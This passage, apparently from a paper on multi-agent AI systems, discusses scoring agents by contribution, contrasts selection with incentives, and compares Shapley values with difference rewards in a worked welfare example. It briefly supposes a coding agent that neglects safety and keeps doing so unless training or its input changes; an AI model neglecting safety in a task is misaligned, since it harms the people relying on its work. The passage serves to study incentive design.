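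Real teams may well have both problems. A programmer and a tester can be worth much more together than apart, and it is hard to estimate what a report would have looked like without one of its contributors. The simulation contained no language models, and Eslami leaves to future work whether such scores can align individual agents with the system's welfare.

Choosing agents by their scores is also different from giving them incentives. If a coder neglects safety, a low score may lead the system to stop using it, but the coder will behave the same way unless training changes the model or information about the score in its input changes its output. The counterfactual credit methods described in the section on one-shot games use the score to update the models. The score then works as a payoff, so the earlier results about errors in payoffs apply.

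The choice of score also affects welfare. Eslami's method draws on Shapley values, which usually have a potential other than welfare. Suppose either of two checking agents could find every error in a program, and finding them is worth 10. Each has a Shapley share of 5, although the second checker adds nothing once the first is running. If running a checker costs 3, agents rewarded by Shapley share would both take part, and welfare would be 4. Under the difference reward, the second checker would stay out, and welfare would be 7.
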